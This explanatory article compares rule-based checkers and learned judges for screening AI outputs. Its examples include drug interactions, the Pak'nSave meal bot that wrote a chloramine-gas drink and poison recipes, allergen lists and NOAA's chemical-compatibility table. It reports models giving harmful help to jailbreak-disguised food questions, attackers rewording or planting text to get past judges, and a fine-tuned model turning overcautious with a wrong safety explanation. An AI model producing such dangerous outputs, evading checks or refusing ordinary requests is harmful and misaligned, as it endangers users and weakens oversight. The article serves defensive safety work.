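# Rule-Based Checkers and Learned Judgment for Guarding AI Outputs

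## What rule-based checkers and learned judges do

A company that builds a product on a language model can put a check between the model's output and the person or machine that receives it. A rule-based checker is a program outside the model that applies fixed rules to the output and always returns the same result for the same input. It often uses a curated database, which is a collection of facts that experts compile and keep up to date, such as pairs of drugs that interact. A learned judge is a trained model that classifies outputs as safe or unsafe. A hybrid checker uses a learned model for part of the work and fixed rules for the rest. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells both kinds of check in one product. Its *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists exact-match word filters, custom text patterns and logical rules alongside learned filters for categories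 such as hate and violence. Customers set how strict each learned filter is.

Suppose a health chatbot tells a user who takes Coumadin that Advil is fine for a sore knee. Coumadin is a brand of warfarin, which slows blood clotting, and Advil is a brand of ibuprofen. Taking them together raises the risk of serious bleeding, but nothing in the wording of the advice looks alarming.

### The rule-based check, step by step

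The program first extracts the drug names from the sentence. That is easy here and harder if the chatbot wrote "your blood thinner" instead.

The checker then matches the words in the output to the right entries in a database. An interaction table may have a row for ibuprofen and warfarin but none for Advil and Coumadin. RxNorm, a standard vocabulary of drug names from the US government, exists partly to solve this problem. The National Library of Medicine's *RxNorm API* has separate functions for looking up an exact name, finding approximate matches, suggesting spellings and finding the generic for a branded product. Looser matching catches more misspellings but also picks the wrong drug more often.

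Once the program has both entries, it looks up the rule for the pair. In the commercial database Micromedex, for example, each interaction has ratings for severity, onset and documentation, and advice on managing it. Merative's *Micromedex® solutions drug interactions policy* lists anticoagulants, which include warfarin, among the drug types whose additive effects commonly harm patients.

Finally, the program acts by blocking the output, attaching a warning, rewriting the text or sending the case to a person. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation*, the documentation of a software library for such checks, lists more options, including only logging the failure, asking the model again with a note on what went wrong, and returning nothing. The choice matters because a check that detects the bleeding risk but only logs it does not protect the man with the sore knee.

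An interaction table works as a blocklist, which stops only the items it lists, whereas an allowlist permits only the items it lists. Both kinds of list are incomplete in practice, so a blocklist lets through hazards that its compilers never considered, while an allowlist stops harmless items that its compilers never considered.

### Two kinds of learned judge

The older kind is a classifier, which turns an output into a number, say 0.83. The operator picks a threshold above which the system treats the output as dangerous. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers traditionally build a classifier by curating thousands of examples that people have labeled safe or unsafe under some policy. Developers can also generate the examples from written rules. The classifier is not given the policy's text and has to infer the boundary from the labels, so changing the policy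 means training it again. A classifier whose training examples covered only threats and slurs would probably score the Advil sentence near zero, because it resembles many harmless sentences about knees.

The newer kind is a language model that reads a written policy together with the output and reasons to a verdict. One line in the policy about dangerous drug combinations might be enough here, if the model has already learned about warfarin and ibuprofen. It can also handle an output that says "your blood thinner" instead of naming warfarin. But its verdict can't be traced to a database row, and it's uncertain whether the model has learned about a rarer pair. The main attraction is that an operator can change the policy by editing the text, but OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its policy-reading models. Policy-reading models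 also need a lot of computing power. In some OpenAI launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of the total.

Giving a model a policy also doesn't guarantee that the model will apply it. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify the exact set of policy rules that a conversation broke. GPT-5.5, the best overall of the models tested, got the whole set right in 54.0% of cases when the rules stood alone, 35.3% when exceptions and conditions were added, and 12.9% when the policies were recast in invented concepts. This test is much harsher than asking for a "safe" or "unsafe" label, because a typical case had about six violated rules and any mistake counted as a failure. Still, most organizations have policies full of exceptions.

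Practitioners disagree about how much speed matters when choosing a checker. hamel.dev's *Can my evaluators also be used to automatically fix or correct outputs*, part of a guide to testing AI products, separates guardrails, which run before the user sees anything, from evaluators, which run afterwards. It holds that one would almost never use a slow or non-deterministic language-model judge as a guardrail. OpenAI does use such a judge as a guardrail, to block unsafe images and video during generation. In other settings, it lets the judge run alongside the response and intervene late. Some models also fall between rule-based checkers and learned judges. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested "decision models", which read a written criterion but return only probabilities over the permitted answers. On grading tasks (essays, dialogues, chatbot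 replies), conventional language-model judges cost 16 to 357 times as much, and each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

Both kinds of judge are separate from the main model, so an operator can replace or retune them without changing the chatbot. Safety training, by contrast, builds refusals into the same weights that write the answer. OpenAI uses both methods, training its chat models to respond safely and then adding classifiers as a further layer. Refusal training also mostly concerns requests that the model should decline. In the Advil case, the request was allowed but the answer was wrong, and a model that did not detect the error would have had no reason to refuse.

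### Counting the errors

A check can fail in two ways. A miss, or false negative, is a dangerous output that it lets through. A false alarm, or false positive, is a safe output that it flags. Write $C$ for the dangerous outputs it catches, $M$ for misses, $F$ for false alarms and $P$ for the safe outputs it correctly passes. Then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{C}{C+M}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{P}{P+F}, \qquad \text{positive predictive value} = \frac{C}{C+F}.$$

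Sensitivity is the share of dangerous outputs that the check flags, and specificity is the share of safe outputs that it passes. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct. In machine-learning papers, sensitivity is called "recall" and positive predictive value is called "precision".

Moving a threshold trades sensitivity against specificity. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, show this with a screening score for prostate cancer in 2,162 men. At a cutoff of 0.08, the score had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 16%. Lowering the cutoff to 0.05 gave 99.6% and 3%, and raising it to 0.15 gave 72% and 57%. Different checkers can also make different trade-offs. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) compared a rule-based checker with a language-model judge on errors in molecular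 formulas. The rule-based checker had a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.51, while the judge had 0.71 and 0.86. For every 100 real errors, the rule-based checker would catch 92 and raise about 88 false alarms, while the judge would catch 71 and raise about 12.

How often a flag is right depends heavily on how rare the danger is. Take 10,000 outputs of which 100 are dangerous, and a check with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, which sounds respectable. It catches 90 of the 100. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 safe outputs, which is 495 false alarms. Of 585 flags, 90 are right, or about 15%. If 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs were dangerous, the same check would make 900 catches and 450 false alarms, and two flags in three would be right. In general, with $p$ for the share of outputs that are dangerous,

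$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1-\text{specificity})(1-p)}.$$

When $p$ is 1%, specificity would have to rise to about 99.1% for even half the flags to be right. That is hard to achieve, and people who see mostly wrong warnings start to dismiss them all, which is called alert fatigue.

For a rule-based checker, sensitivity itself breaks down further. The checker catches a hazard only if the database covers it, the program matches it and the rule gives the right verdict. Suppose the database covers 90% of real hazards, matching succeeds for 95% of those, and the rule is right for 98% of what remains. Then

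$$0.90 \times 0.95 \times 0.98 \approx 0.84.$$

Out of 100 hazards, the checker misses ten because it has no entry for them, between four and five because matching fails, and fewer than two because the rule is wrong. So the obvious thing to improve is coverage, the share of real hazards for which the checker has a rule or entry. The matching figure may be too high, though. A drug interaction involves two names, and if the program gets each one right 95% of the time independently, it gets both right only about 90% of the time, which lowers the share of hazards caught to roughly 0.80.

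### Two checks on the same output

Suppose an output must pass two checks in series. One misses 20% of dangerous outputs and the other misses 10%. If their errors are independent, together they miss 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% of dangerous outputs. If every dangerous output that gets past the better check also gets past the weaker one, the pair misses 10% and the weaker check adds nothing. If the two checks never miss the same output, the pair catches every dangerous output. The individual miss rates don't determine which of these cases holds.

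Combining checks also adds false alarms. *Optimization of Case Definitions for Sensitivity as a Preventive Strategy*, a modelling study of HIV testing, shows that two independent tests with sensitivities $a$ and $b$ have a combined sensitivity of $1-(1-a)(1-b)$ and a combined specificity equal to the product of their specificities. Two checks with 95% specificity each therefore have a combined specificity of about 90%. On the 10,000 outputs above, the pair would catch 98 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise about 965 false alarms, so only 9% of flags would be right.

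An operator can instead require both checks to agree before blocking an output. That makes false alarms rare, but sensitivity drops to 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for topics such as biology and self-harm. A small, fast classifier picks out content that might be relevant, and the slower policy reader checks only that content. The policy reader can't catch anything the classifier misses, so OpenAI tunes the classifier for high recall.

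A rule-based checker and a learned judge seem to err almost independently, at least in the few cases where researchers have measured this. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. A rule-based checker detected 71% of the faults, a majority vote of language-model judges detected 87%, and the two together detected 97%. If their errors were independent, the two together would detect 96%.

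*Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes an invoice-payment agent that combines a language model with code checks, and the combination let through fewer bad invoices than it would have if the two failed independently. Of 300 invoices that should not have been paid, the model alone paid 178, the code checks alone let 89 through, and the combination paid none. The combination also held 7 of 200 legitimate invoices, against 2 for the model alone. The zero probably overstates how well the combination works. On a separate set of 600 bad invoices, run blind before the developers added further checks, it let 29 through. Independent failures would have let through about 98, so the two still tended to fail on different invoices. All of these results come from a hackathon entry with a small model and synthetic data. *Hybrid AI Patterns* also raises the question of what the system should do when the call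 to the model fails. It can hold everything until the model is back, or use the rules alone and accept their misses in the meantime.

Two learned judges are a worse bargain. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, ran nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, where independence predicts fewer than one. If the average correlation between the errors of $n$ judges is $\rho$, the panel carries about as much information as

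$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With $\rho = 0.391$, Kohli's nine come to 2.18.

Judges built on better models still tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that three frontier judges from three different companies, each 91–93% accurate at choosing the better of two answers, made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. On pairs from a safety dataset, the same three judges were only 71% accurate on average, and their errors were just as correlated. Rao and Callison-Burch sent a decision model's uncertain cases to a language-model judge and gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, because the two were mostly wrong on the same cases.

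A second model still helps. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), one review from each of two models found 85 of 150 known errors, while two reviews by the same model found 64. The two-model result also fell short of what would be expected if the models missed errors independently. None of these panels did quite the same job as a safety filter, and the evidence for mixed pairs is limited. Still, it suggests that an operator who already has a learned judge will probably gain more from adding a set of rules than from adding another judge.

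### What "no entry found" means

Suppose the chatbot had recommended a drug that came on the market last month. The program would extract the name, find no interaction and let the advice through. The Medical Letter's *Drug Interactions*, a reference for clinicians, displays "No Interactions Found" when it has no listing for a drug or a pair, and its publisher warns that drugs without a listing may still interact. Drugs missing from its index have not been evaluated. The reference also omits some kinds of interaction, such as whether two drugs can share an intravenous line. Plumb's, a veterinary reference, uses the label "No data" both for pairs that its team has not yet evaluated and for pairs for which no data exist, according to its article *What does “No data” mean in the drug interaction checker classifications?*

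Merative does not create Micromedex entries for pairs that researchers have studied and cleared, or for interactions supported only by animal or test-tube data. This policy reasonably keeps trivial warnings away from busy clinicians. But when a search returns nothing, the pair may be harmless, the interaction may be unproven, or nobody may have studied it. A failed match upstream can produce the same empty result.

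In the example of 10,000 outputs, the check passes 9,415, of which 10 are dangerous, so a pass cuts the average risk from 1% to about 0.1%. But for a drug outside the database, the checker's sensitivity is zero, so a pass doesn't change the risk. A more careful program would return a third verdict, "not evaluated", whenever a name has no match in the index, and send those cases to a person or a learned judge. An allowlist does something similar by default, since it stops anything unknown.

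### Coverage, brittleness, evasion and maintenance

Anyone considering a check for a particular hazard needs to find out four things. The first is how much of the hazard it covers, and whether more work would help. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, studied commands that AI agents run on computers. Some are plainly dangerous, like one that erases a disk. Whether others are dangerous depends on intent, because a command that sends data to a monitoring service can look the same as one that sends it to a thief. After Yang wrote an extra set of rules, accuracy on new cases rose from 48% to 56%, but it did not improve in the three categories that depended on intent. Language-model judges reached about 84–85%. Rules are better suited to checking drug pairs, because much of the danger can be identified from the names alone.

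Innocent variations in wording can trip up both rule-based checkers and learned judges. A misspelling or an unlisted brand name can make a lookup fail. Zhang and colleagues found GPT-5.5, acting as a learned judge, reacting to keywords and treating statements that the chatbot had denied or attributed to someone else as ones the chatbot endorsed.

A miss rate measured on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to how often a checker will miss deliberate evasion, because an attacker can reword a request until it passes. Wording that gets past fixed rules once will get past them every time. If the checker is a learned judge, the attacker may be able to plant text in the output that argues for approving it.

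Someone has to keep rule-based checkers and learned judges current. New drugs need new entries, classifiers need new examples, and written policies need editing. This upkeep can stop. On January 2, 2024, the National Library of Medicine discontinued the drug-interaction feature in RxNav, its public browser for drug names. Developers who had relied on it had to go to the underlying sources or find another database.

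## Recipe generators, household poisons and allergen lists

In June 2023, the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave launched a web tool called the Savey Meal-bot. Shoppers entered at least three leftover ingredients, and a language model wrote a recipe that used them. The bot became best known for suggesting a drink that would have given off toxic gas. The chain retired it in March 2025, after 144,000 visits and about 88,300 unique recipes, according to an update to PAK'nSAVE's *Introducing the Savey Meal-bot* (2023).

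### What happened at Pak'nSave

In early August 2023, a political commentator named Liam Hehir told Pak'nSave's AI meal bot that he had water, bleach and ammonia. It gave him a recipe for "aromatic water mix", to be served chilled. Other people also entered toxic ingredients, and Newshub's *Pak'nSave's AI meal bot suggests recipes for toxic gas and poisonous meals* (2023) describes recipes for a sandwich filled with ant-poison jelly and for bread coated in methanol, glue and turpentine.

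News outlets disagreed about the gas. Hehir's own post said it was chlorine, and so did stories such as Irish Examiner's *Supermarket AI meal planner app suggests recipe that would create deadly chlorine*. Gizmodo's *Supermarket AI Offers Recipe for Mom's Famous Mustard Gas* has a third gas in its headline, but its text, which the editors corrected on August 11, gives chloramine. Newshub and the Australian broadcaster SBS also reported chloramine, and they were right. Household bleach is a solution of sodium hypochlorite, which reacts with ammonia:

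$$\mathrm{NH_3 + NaOCl \rightarrow NH_2Cl + NaOH}$$

The first product, chloramine ($\mathrm{NH_2Cl}$), irritates the eyes, throat and lungs, and high concentrations can kill. Mixing bleach with an acid produces chlorine. The bot called its drink refreshing and mentioned no gas, so a checker that searched the recipe for the names of toxic gases would have found nothing, and would have had to look at the ingredients instead.

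Foodstuffs, the parent company of Pak'nSave, told Newshub that the bot's safeguards already included "rules to prevent the use of items that aren't ingredients". When Newshub staff tried the bot, it mostly failed to recognise what they entered. The company may have tightened the rules by then, or the rules may have had gaps from the start. Users also had to confirm that they were over 18, and they saw a notice that no human had reviewed the recipes.

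The company then replaced the text box with a fixed list of ingredients for shoppers to choose from, according to The Decoder's *GPT grocery bot generating poison recipes*. This allowlist took the place of whatever rules had failed. DailyAI, a news site, tried the new version and got a "Spring Onion Brisket Cupcake Juice Marmite Hot Sauce Surprise", which is odd but not poisonous.

### A blocklist, an allowlist or a judge

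A blocklist with entries for bleach and ammonia would have stopped Hehir's drink. It would also have stopped the ant-poison sandwich if it matched "poison" inside longer phrases. But people kept thinking of new ingredients to try. One user got a stew with 500 grams of human flesh, an ingredient that someone compiling a list of household poisons would probably not have included. The list would also need an entry for "Janola", a local brand of bleach that a New Zealander might type. Blocklists raise false alarms too. An entry for ammonia could block baker's ammonia, which is a raising agent for biscuits.

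The allowlist blocks bleach, Janola and human flesh without anyone having to anticipate them. It's probably the best single check for a tool like this, because a supermarket already has a list of the foods it sells. But shoppers can't enter unlisted foods they have in the fridge, such as pūhā, a leafy green in Māori cooking. Foodstuffs had counted 35,000 recipes by mid-August 2023, so only about 53,000 of the final total came in the following nineteen months. The novelty had worn off by then, which may explain the slowdown even if the shorter list of ingredients had no effect.

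An allowlist of foods still lets some dangerous recipes through because it checks each ingredient separately, without checking how the recipe uses them. Red kidney beans belong on any list of foods, but they are poisonous if undercooked. The company's list also restricted only what shoppers entered, not what the model wrote. Gizmodo noticed before the change that the bot sometimes added ingredients shoppers hadn't entered, such as bread or milk. A program would have to check the finished recipe as well to catch these additions.

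A learned judge might have caught the drink too. The Decoder reports that the bot and the ordinary ChatGPT both ran on GPT-3.5, but that ChatGPT refused to write a recipe for the same three ingredients because of toxic gases. The Grocer, a British trade magazine, reports a similar answer from ChatGPT. So the model could identify the danger, but it wrote the recipe anyway when its job was to make a dish from whatever the user entered. A second call to the model, asking only whether the recipe was safe, would probably have been enough. But this is a guess from a couple of conversations, which don't show how often the model would have missed the danger.

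### Matching ingredients to allergens

Hehir told Newshub that "you'd have to be a real idiot" to make his drink. Allergens are harder to spot. A person with a fish allergy could follow a recipe that calls for Worcestershire sauce without knowing that the sauce contains anchovies. The checker has to compare the recipe with what a particular person can't eat, because an allowlist of foods would let peanuts, milk and fish through.

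Food-labelling laws provide a starting point for a checker's allergen list. In the United States, the Food Allergen Labeling and Consumer Protection Act of 2004 named eight major allergens: milk, eggs, fish, crustacean shellfish, tree nuts, peanuts, wheat and soybeans. Sesame became the ninth in January 2023. The European Union's Regulation 1169/2011 lists fourteen: cereals containing gluten, crustaceans, eggs, fish, peanuts, soybeans, milk, nuts, celery, mustard, sesame, sulphites, lupin and molluscs. A checker built on the American list would have no entry for mustard or for molluscs such as squid.

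Suppose a chatbot writes a recipe with six ingredients, and a simple program searches each ingredient's name for the words "milk", "egg", "fish", "shellfish", "tree nut", "peanut", "wheat", "soy" and "sesame".

| Ingredient | Word found | Major US allergens it usually contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggplant | egg | none | false alarm |
| Coconut milk | milk | none | false alarm |
| Soy sauce | soy | soy, wheat | soy caught, wheat missed |
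| Worcestershire sauce | none | fish | miss |
| Tahini | none | sesame | miss |
| Peanuts | peanut | peanut | caught |

Two of the program's four flags are correct, so its positive predictive value is 50%. It finds two of the recipe's five allergens, a sensitivity of 40%. These figures depend on the ingredients chosen, and the program would do much better on a recipe for scrambled eggs.

Matching whole words instead of fragments fixes the eggplant error, but then the program misses the milk in "buttermilk" and needs plural forms to find "peanuts". A programmer can add an exception for coconut milk, but it must not cover coconut milk powder, which often contains milk protein.

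The better fix is a curated database that records what each food contains. An entry for soy sauce would list soy and wheat, and an entry for tahini would list sesame. With correct entries for all six ingredients, the program would catch all five allergens and raise no false alarms. Someone still has to decide how to handle foods whose recipes vary. Tamari, a kind of soy sauce, usually contains no wheat, and vegan Worcestershire sauce has no anchovies. Lea & Perrins makes its British Worcestershire sauce with barley malt vinegar and its American one with distilled vinegar, which matters to people who avoid gluten. Entries that list everything a food might contain will cause false alarms about tamari, but entries based on the usual recipe will miss the barley.

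Allergen definitions also change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counted coconut as a tree nut until January 2025, so a database last updated in 2024 may still flag coconut milk for people with nut allergies. Some people are allergic to coconut itself, so an operator might reasonably keep a separate entry for them.

Even a perfect database of ingredients would miss cross-contact, which happens when traces of an allergen get into food from shared equipment or a dirty chopping board. "May contain" warnings on packets are voluntary in the United States, and the checker can't tell from a recipe which brand the cook will use. Manufacturers also change their products. In the months before the sesame rule took effect, several large American bakeries and restaurant chains began adding sesame to their bread, because declaring it was easier than keeping every trace off the production line.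 A database entry for hamburger buns that was right in 2021 could be wrong for a particular brand by 2023. The checker can remind users to read the label, but if it does so for every recipe, they will probably stop noticing.

Vij, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Recipe Generation*, built a hybrid checker for allergens. The program extracts the ingredients from a generated recipe, finds the closest match in a database of allergens and swaps in the substitute that the database suggests. It matches by meaning instead of spelling, which should help with unfamiliar names but could also return the wrong entry. The team also tried telling the model in its prompt to avoid the allergens. Recipes from both methods covered fewer of the requested ingredients than ordinary recipes, though removing an allergen lowers that score by design. A language-model judge rated the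 safety of the substitutions on a five-point scale, which is a weak test because the judge could overlook the same hidden ingredient as the model that wrote the recipe.

A learned judge can also check claims about allergens directly. Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026) mainly studied X-ray reports in *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*, but they also trained a small model on recipes. The model was given a recipe's directions, a statement that one of six allergens was present or absent, and sentences from Wikipedia as evidence. At a threshold where it accepted 90% of well-supported statements, it also accepted 49.3% of the statements that the recipe contradicted. A word-based baseline accepted 89.8% of them, but it was not given the recipe, so the result doesn't show how the model compares with an allergen lookup. A larger model might do better,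 but someone with a serious allergy could not rely on a judge that accepts about half of the false statements.

### Safety facts that models know but don't mention

Some food is dangerous because of the eater's age, and here too the user may not know to ask. SAGE-Eval, a benchmark that Yueh-Han, Davidson and Lake published in 2025, tests whether models warn about the danger without being asked. The researchers collected 104 safety facts from health, safety and regulatory authorities and turned each one into many prompts from users who seem unaware of the hazard. The prompts cover seven domains. A typical user might mention packing melon balls for a baby's lunch and ask what else to include. A good answer warns that the baby could choke on them.

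To pass a fact, a model had to answer every prompt about it safely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the models Yueh-Han, Davidson and Lake tested, passed about 60 of the 104 facts, or 58%. Newer models have since replaced it, so this figure may not reflect how current models would score. But the researchers also found only a weak correlation between a model's general capability and its score, which is a reason not to assume that newer models have solved the problem.

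Requiring every answer to be safe is a harsh standard, so the benchmark also has a more gradual measure. Let $S(\tau)$ be the share of facts for which a model gives a safe answer to at least a fraction $\tau$ of the prompts. The "area under the safety curve" is the average of $S(\tau)$ over a range of $\tau$. A model that gave safe answers to 90% of the prompts for each fact would pass none under the strict standard, but its area under the curve would be about 0.9.

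Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, tried to train models to mention what they already know. They start with two copies of the same model. One copy, the student, sees only the user's question $\tilde{x}$ and writes an answer. The other copy, the teacher, sees $x$, which is the same question with the relevant safety fact added. For each token $y_t$ (a word or part of a word) in the student's answer, the training computes

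$$\delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that a copy gives to that token after the earlier ones, $y_{<t}$. When $\delta_t$ is large, the student has written something that the teacher, knowing the safety fact, finds unlikely. Training then makes the student less likely to write it. In ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, the student learns to copy answers that the teacher wrote in advance.

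Han and colleagues trained three fairly small open models on 5,616 SAGE-Eval prompts and tested them on 5,681 prompts from other domains, so the models could not succeed by memorizing the training facts. The new method beat ordinary fine-tuning on two of the models and matched it on the third. It also made Llama 3.1 8B, whose area under the curve on harmless questions about similar subjects fell from 0.89 to 0.81, too cautious. The other two models did no worse on those questions than before training.

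One of their examples concerns a user who wants a recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old. The safety fact is that children under 24 months should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave a recipe and said the tomatoes could be halved or left whole. After the new training, it declined and warned about choking. But it attributed the danger to the tomato's seeds and thin skin, when the main danger is its size and round shape. A parent who believed this might think that removing the skin and seeds made the tomatoes safe.

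The teacher in this method is much like a hybrid checker, since it combines a curated fact with a model that applies it. An operator could do the same without any training by looking up the right fact and adding it to the prompt. But the operator's program would have to work out which facts apply, which is difficult when a parent asks for "finger food for a first birthday" and mentions neither tomatoes nor an age in months. A trained model can skip the lookup, but Han and colleagues note that their method adds no new knowledge. If a food company recalled a product last week, the model would still need to get that information from a database.

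### Malicious questions about food

Unlike SAGE-Eval, where users mean no harm, *Cooking Up Risks* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) deals with malicious questions. The team took 356 rules from FDA food safety guidance, such as keeping raw meat away from ready-to-eat food, and had GPT-5 write questions as if from people who wanted to cause harm by breaking them. The resulting benchmark, FoodGuardBench, has 2,124 of these malicious questions, 1,000 harmless ones, and 16,992 disguised versions of the malicious questions, made with eight published methods for getting past safety measures.

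On average, twelve language models gave harmful help with 11.62% of the plain malicious questions and 25.51% of the disguised ones. An attacker who knew which disguise worked best on each model would have succeeded 60.59% of the time. So a test with a single disguise could make a model look much safer than it is.

Luo and colleagues then tested four general-purpose learned judges that screen questions before the main model answers them. On average, the judges passed 96.25% of the harmless questions but caught only 55.80% of the disguised malicious ones. Detection varied a lot by disguise, and no judge caught more than 0.1% of the questions that used one particular disguise. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard caught the most disguised questions overall, about 73%, but it also flagged 9% of the harmless ones, compared with about 2% for each of the other three.

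The researchers also made a specialist judge, FoodGuard-4B, by training one of the four general judges further on 956 malicious questions, disguised in three of the eight ways, and 450 harmless ones. On new questions, with the five disguises it had not seen, its accuracy was 97.64%. This figure includes harmless questions, so it isn't directly comparable with the 55.80%. Of the malicious questions in those five disguises, FoodGuard-4B caught 97.4%, the four general judges caught 57.7% on average, and the model it started from, which is the same size, caught 52%. FoodGuard-4B also passed all 500 harmless test questions in their plain form.

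It's less clear how well FoodGuard-4B would work outside the benchmark. GPT-5 wrote both the training and test questions from the same set of rules, so the judge may have learned to recognise that style of question. Luo and colleagues have not tested it on hazards that the rules leave out. They tested it only on what users ask, not on the recipes that models write, and they did not study bad advice to ordinary users. A judge that screens only questions could not catch a model that recommends whole cherry tomatoes in answer to an innocent question about toddler snacks.

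None of this evidence concerns allergens, because FoodGuardBench's five categories are contamination, preparation, temperature control, hygiene and storage. Luo and colleagues leave the study of people with severe allergies to future work. For detecting the fish in Worcestershire sauce, a database entry is probably safer than a judge that nobody has tested on allergens.

Fixed rules may also suit temperature control, the category where all twelve models gave harmful help most often (29.75% of the time on average, compared with about 25% in each of the others). The FDA's model Food Code sets a minimum of 74 °C for cooking poultry, which a program can compare with the temperature in a recipe. Vij and colleagues used a similar check to grade their recipes, extracting temperatures and times and comparing them with normal ranges for the cooking method. But many recipes say only to cook the chicken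 until golden, so the program has no number to compare.

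## A government table of chemicals that must not be mixed

A list of permitted ingredients, like the one the New Zealand supermarket adopted, is used to check substances one at a time, but some dangers arise only when substances are mixed. In 1998, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which helps to deal with chemical spills, introduced a free program for checking combinations, the Chemical Reactivity Worksheet (CRW). The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), whose safety center now maintains the program, describes its users as emergency responders, planners and the chemical industry. AIChE's *CRW Overview* gives the example of a train derailment that mixes chemicals. CAMEO Chemicals, a database that NOAA develops with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), uses the same method.

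### Why the table lists groups

A table covering every pair of $n$ substances needs $n(n-1)/2$ entries. For 6,000 substances that is 17,997,000, which matches the figure of up to 18 million that *CRW 2.0* (Johnson and Farr) gives for the Worksheet's database. Nobody could fill in such a table, because chemists have published little or nothing about many of the pairs.

The Worksheet sorts substances into reactive groups, such as alcohols, ketones and strong oxidizing agents, whose members have similar structures and usually react in similar ways. The table records the hazards of each pair of groups. Version 2.0 had 43 groups, which made 903 pairs of different groups. NOAA's *Browse Reactive Group Datasheets* now lists 68 groups for CAMEO Chemicals, which make 2,278 such pairs. One of the 68 is "Insufficient Information for Classification", for substances that NOAA can't place.

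The idea came from a paper chart. According to AIChE's *Development History*, California's health department prepared a manual for the EPA in 1980 that included a matrix of 41 chemical groups and assigned about 1,650 substances to them. NOAA turned the chart into software, revised the groups and added many more chemicals.

Many substances belong to more than one group. Acrolein, an industrial chemical, counts as both an aldehyde and an unsaturated hydrocarbon. If $G(A)$ and $G(B)$ are the groups of substances $A$ and $B$, and $T(g,h)$ is the table's entry for groups $g$ and $h$, the predicted hazards are

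$$H(A,B) = \bigcup_{g \in G(A),\; h \in G(B)} T(g,h).$$

The program looks up every combination of a group from $A$ with a group from $B$ and collects all the hazards it finds. For a mixture of several chemicals, it repeats this for every pair of chemicals.

Grouping makes the table much easier to maintain. Adding one chemical to a table of 6,000 individual substances would take 6,000 new entries. In the Worksheet, a chemist assigns the new chemical to its groups, and those groups' existing rules apply to it immediately. The program can therefore warn about two chemicals that nobody has ever mixed. But it also applies each rule to chemicals in the group that don't react that way, which causes false alarms.

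### Looking up bleach and ammonia

Suppose a chatbot tells someone to add ammonia to a bucket of bleach. A checker built on CAMEO Chemicals would first match "bleach" to a record. This would succeed because NOAA's *SODIUM HYPOCHLORITE* lists 28 names for the chemical, including Bleach, Clorox and Javex. It would fail for Janola, a New Zealand brand of bleach that is not on the list. Ammonia dissolved in water has more than one record, including NOAA's *AMMONIUM HYDROXIDE*, which lists alternative names such as "ammonia water".

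The checker would then find each chemical's groups. Ammonium hydroxide belongs to "Bases, Weak" and "Water and Aqueous Solutions". The sodium hypochlorite record has a "Strong Oxidizing Agent" alert, which points to the group "Oxidizing Agents, Strong". So the most important entry is probably the one for weak bases with strong oxidizing agents. NOAA's *Oxidizing Agents, Strong* explains that, for each pair of groups, the site displays the predicted hazards, the possible gases and the references behind the prediction.

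In *Understanding chemical compatibility* (2016), the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), the part of AIChE that now runs the Worksheet, used bleach and ammonia to teach factory workers how to read a compatibility chart. The chart covers ammonia solution, bleach, hydrogen peroxide and the sodium hydroxide in drain cleaner. A red "N" marks a potentially hazardous pair, and a yellow "C" marks a less hazardous one that calls for caution. Red arrows point to the bleach and ammonia pair, and CCPS warns that the reaction produces toxic gases.

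A checker that searched the datasheets' ordinary text would be less reliable. The ammonium hydroxide datasheet warns about acids and several other chemicals but doesn't mention bleach, and the sodium hypochlorite datasheet doesn't mention ammonia. A separate NOAA record, *AMMONIA, SOLUTION, WITH MORE THAN 10% BUT NOT MORE THAN 35% AMMONIA*, warns about hypochlorite, so whether the text search caught the mixture would depend on which ammonia record the program matched. Both records describe a weak base, so the group table should give the same warning for either.

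### How NOAA filled in the table

For version 2.0, which NOAA released in 2009, Johnson and Farr went back through the table and looked for evidence. They chose 4 to 10 representative compounds for each group. Their alcohols, for example, ranged from methanol to glycerol. They preferred compounds with only one reactive feature, so that they could attribute a reaction to the right group. They also included single-carbon molecules, which are often the most reactive, because they wanted the table to predict the worst case.

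The staff did no laboratory work. They read encyclopedias and textbooks for background, then relied mainly on *Bretherick's Handbook of Reactive Chemical Hazards*, an annotated bibliography of dangerous reactions and accidents. They usually checked ambiguous reports against abstracts of the original papers. If a case was still unclear, they looked up the compounds' physical and chemical properties and used their own judgment.

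The survey counted only reactions between two substances, with no catalyst, below 100 °C and below three times atmospheric pressure. It assumed concentrated solutions, pure solids or a substantial amount of gas. These limits suit spills and storerooms, where nobody is deliberately heating the chemicals.

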